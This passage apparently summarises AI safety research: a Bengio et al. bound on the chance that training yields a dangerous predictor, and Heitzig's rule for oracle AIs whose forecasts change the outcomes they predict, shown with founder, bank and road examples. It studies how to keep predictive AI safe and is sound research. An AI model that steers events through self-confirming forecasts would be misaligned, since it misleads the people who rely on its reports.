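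Bengio and colleagues also prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. With invented figures of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that both quantities should be small, but they present requirements and a proof, not a trained system, so how reassuring the bound is depends on those arguments.

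Heitzig prefers a rule that leaves no choice about what to report. The oracle reports a set of probabilities, which must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on any part of the set. Readers may also act on none of it, so the set always includes the probability that would hold without a forecast. If several sets qualify, the oracle must report the smallest.

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, and 10%, 80% and 90% are all self-confirming answers. Without a forecast, the chance is 40%. The smallest set contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because a founder who starts from 40% and keeps revising her forecast to account for its effects moves down to 10%. A variant that must include every self-confirming answer gives the whole range from 10% to 90%. The oracle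 has no discretion under either rule, but someone still has to choose the rule.

If the answer has to be an unbroken range, the method gives exactly 5% for the bank, which is also the counterfactual oracle's answer. For the road with the sudden change at 50%, it gives 10% to 90%, assuming that no announcement pushes the chance of a jam outside those limits. With gradual reactions, and a similar assumption about how drivers respond to ranges, it gives 18% to 90%, although 50% is the only figure that would come true if announced. The range reflects the drivers' influence, but it won't help them decide which road to take.
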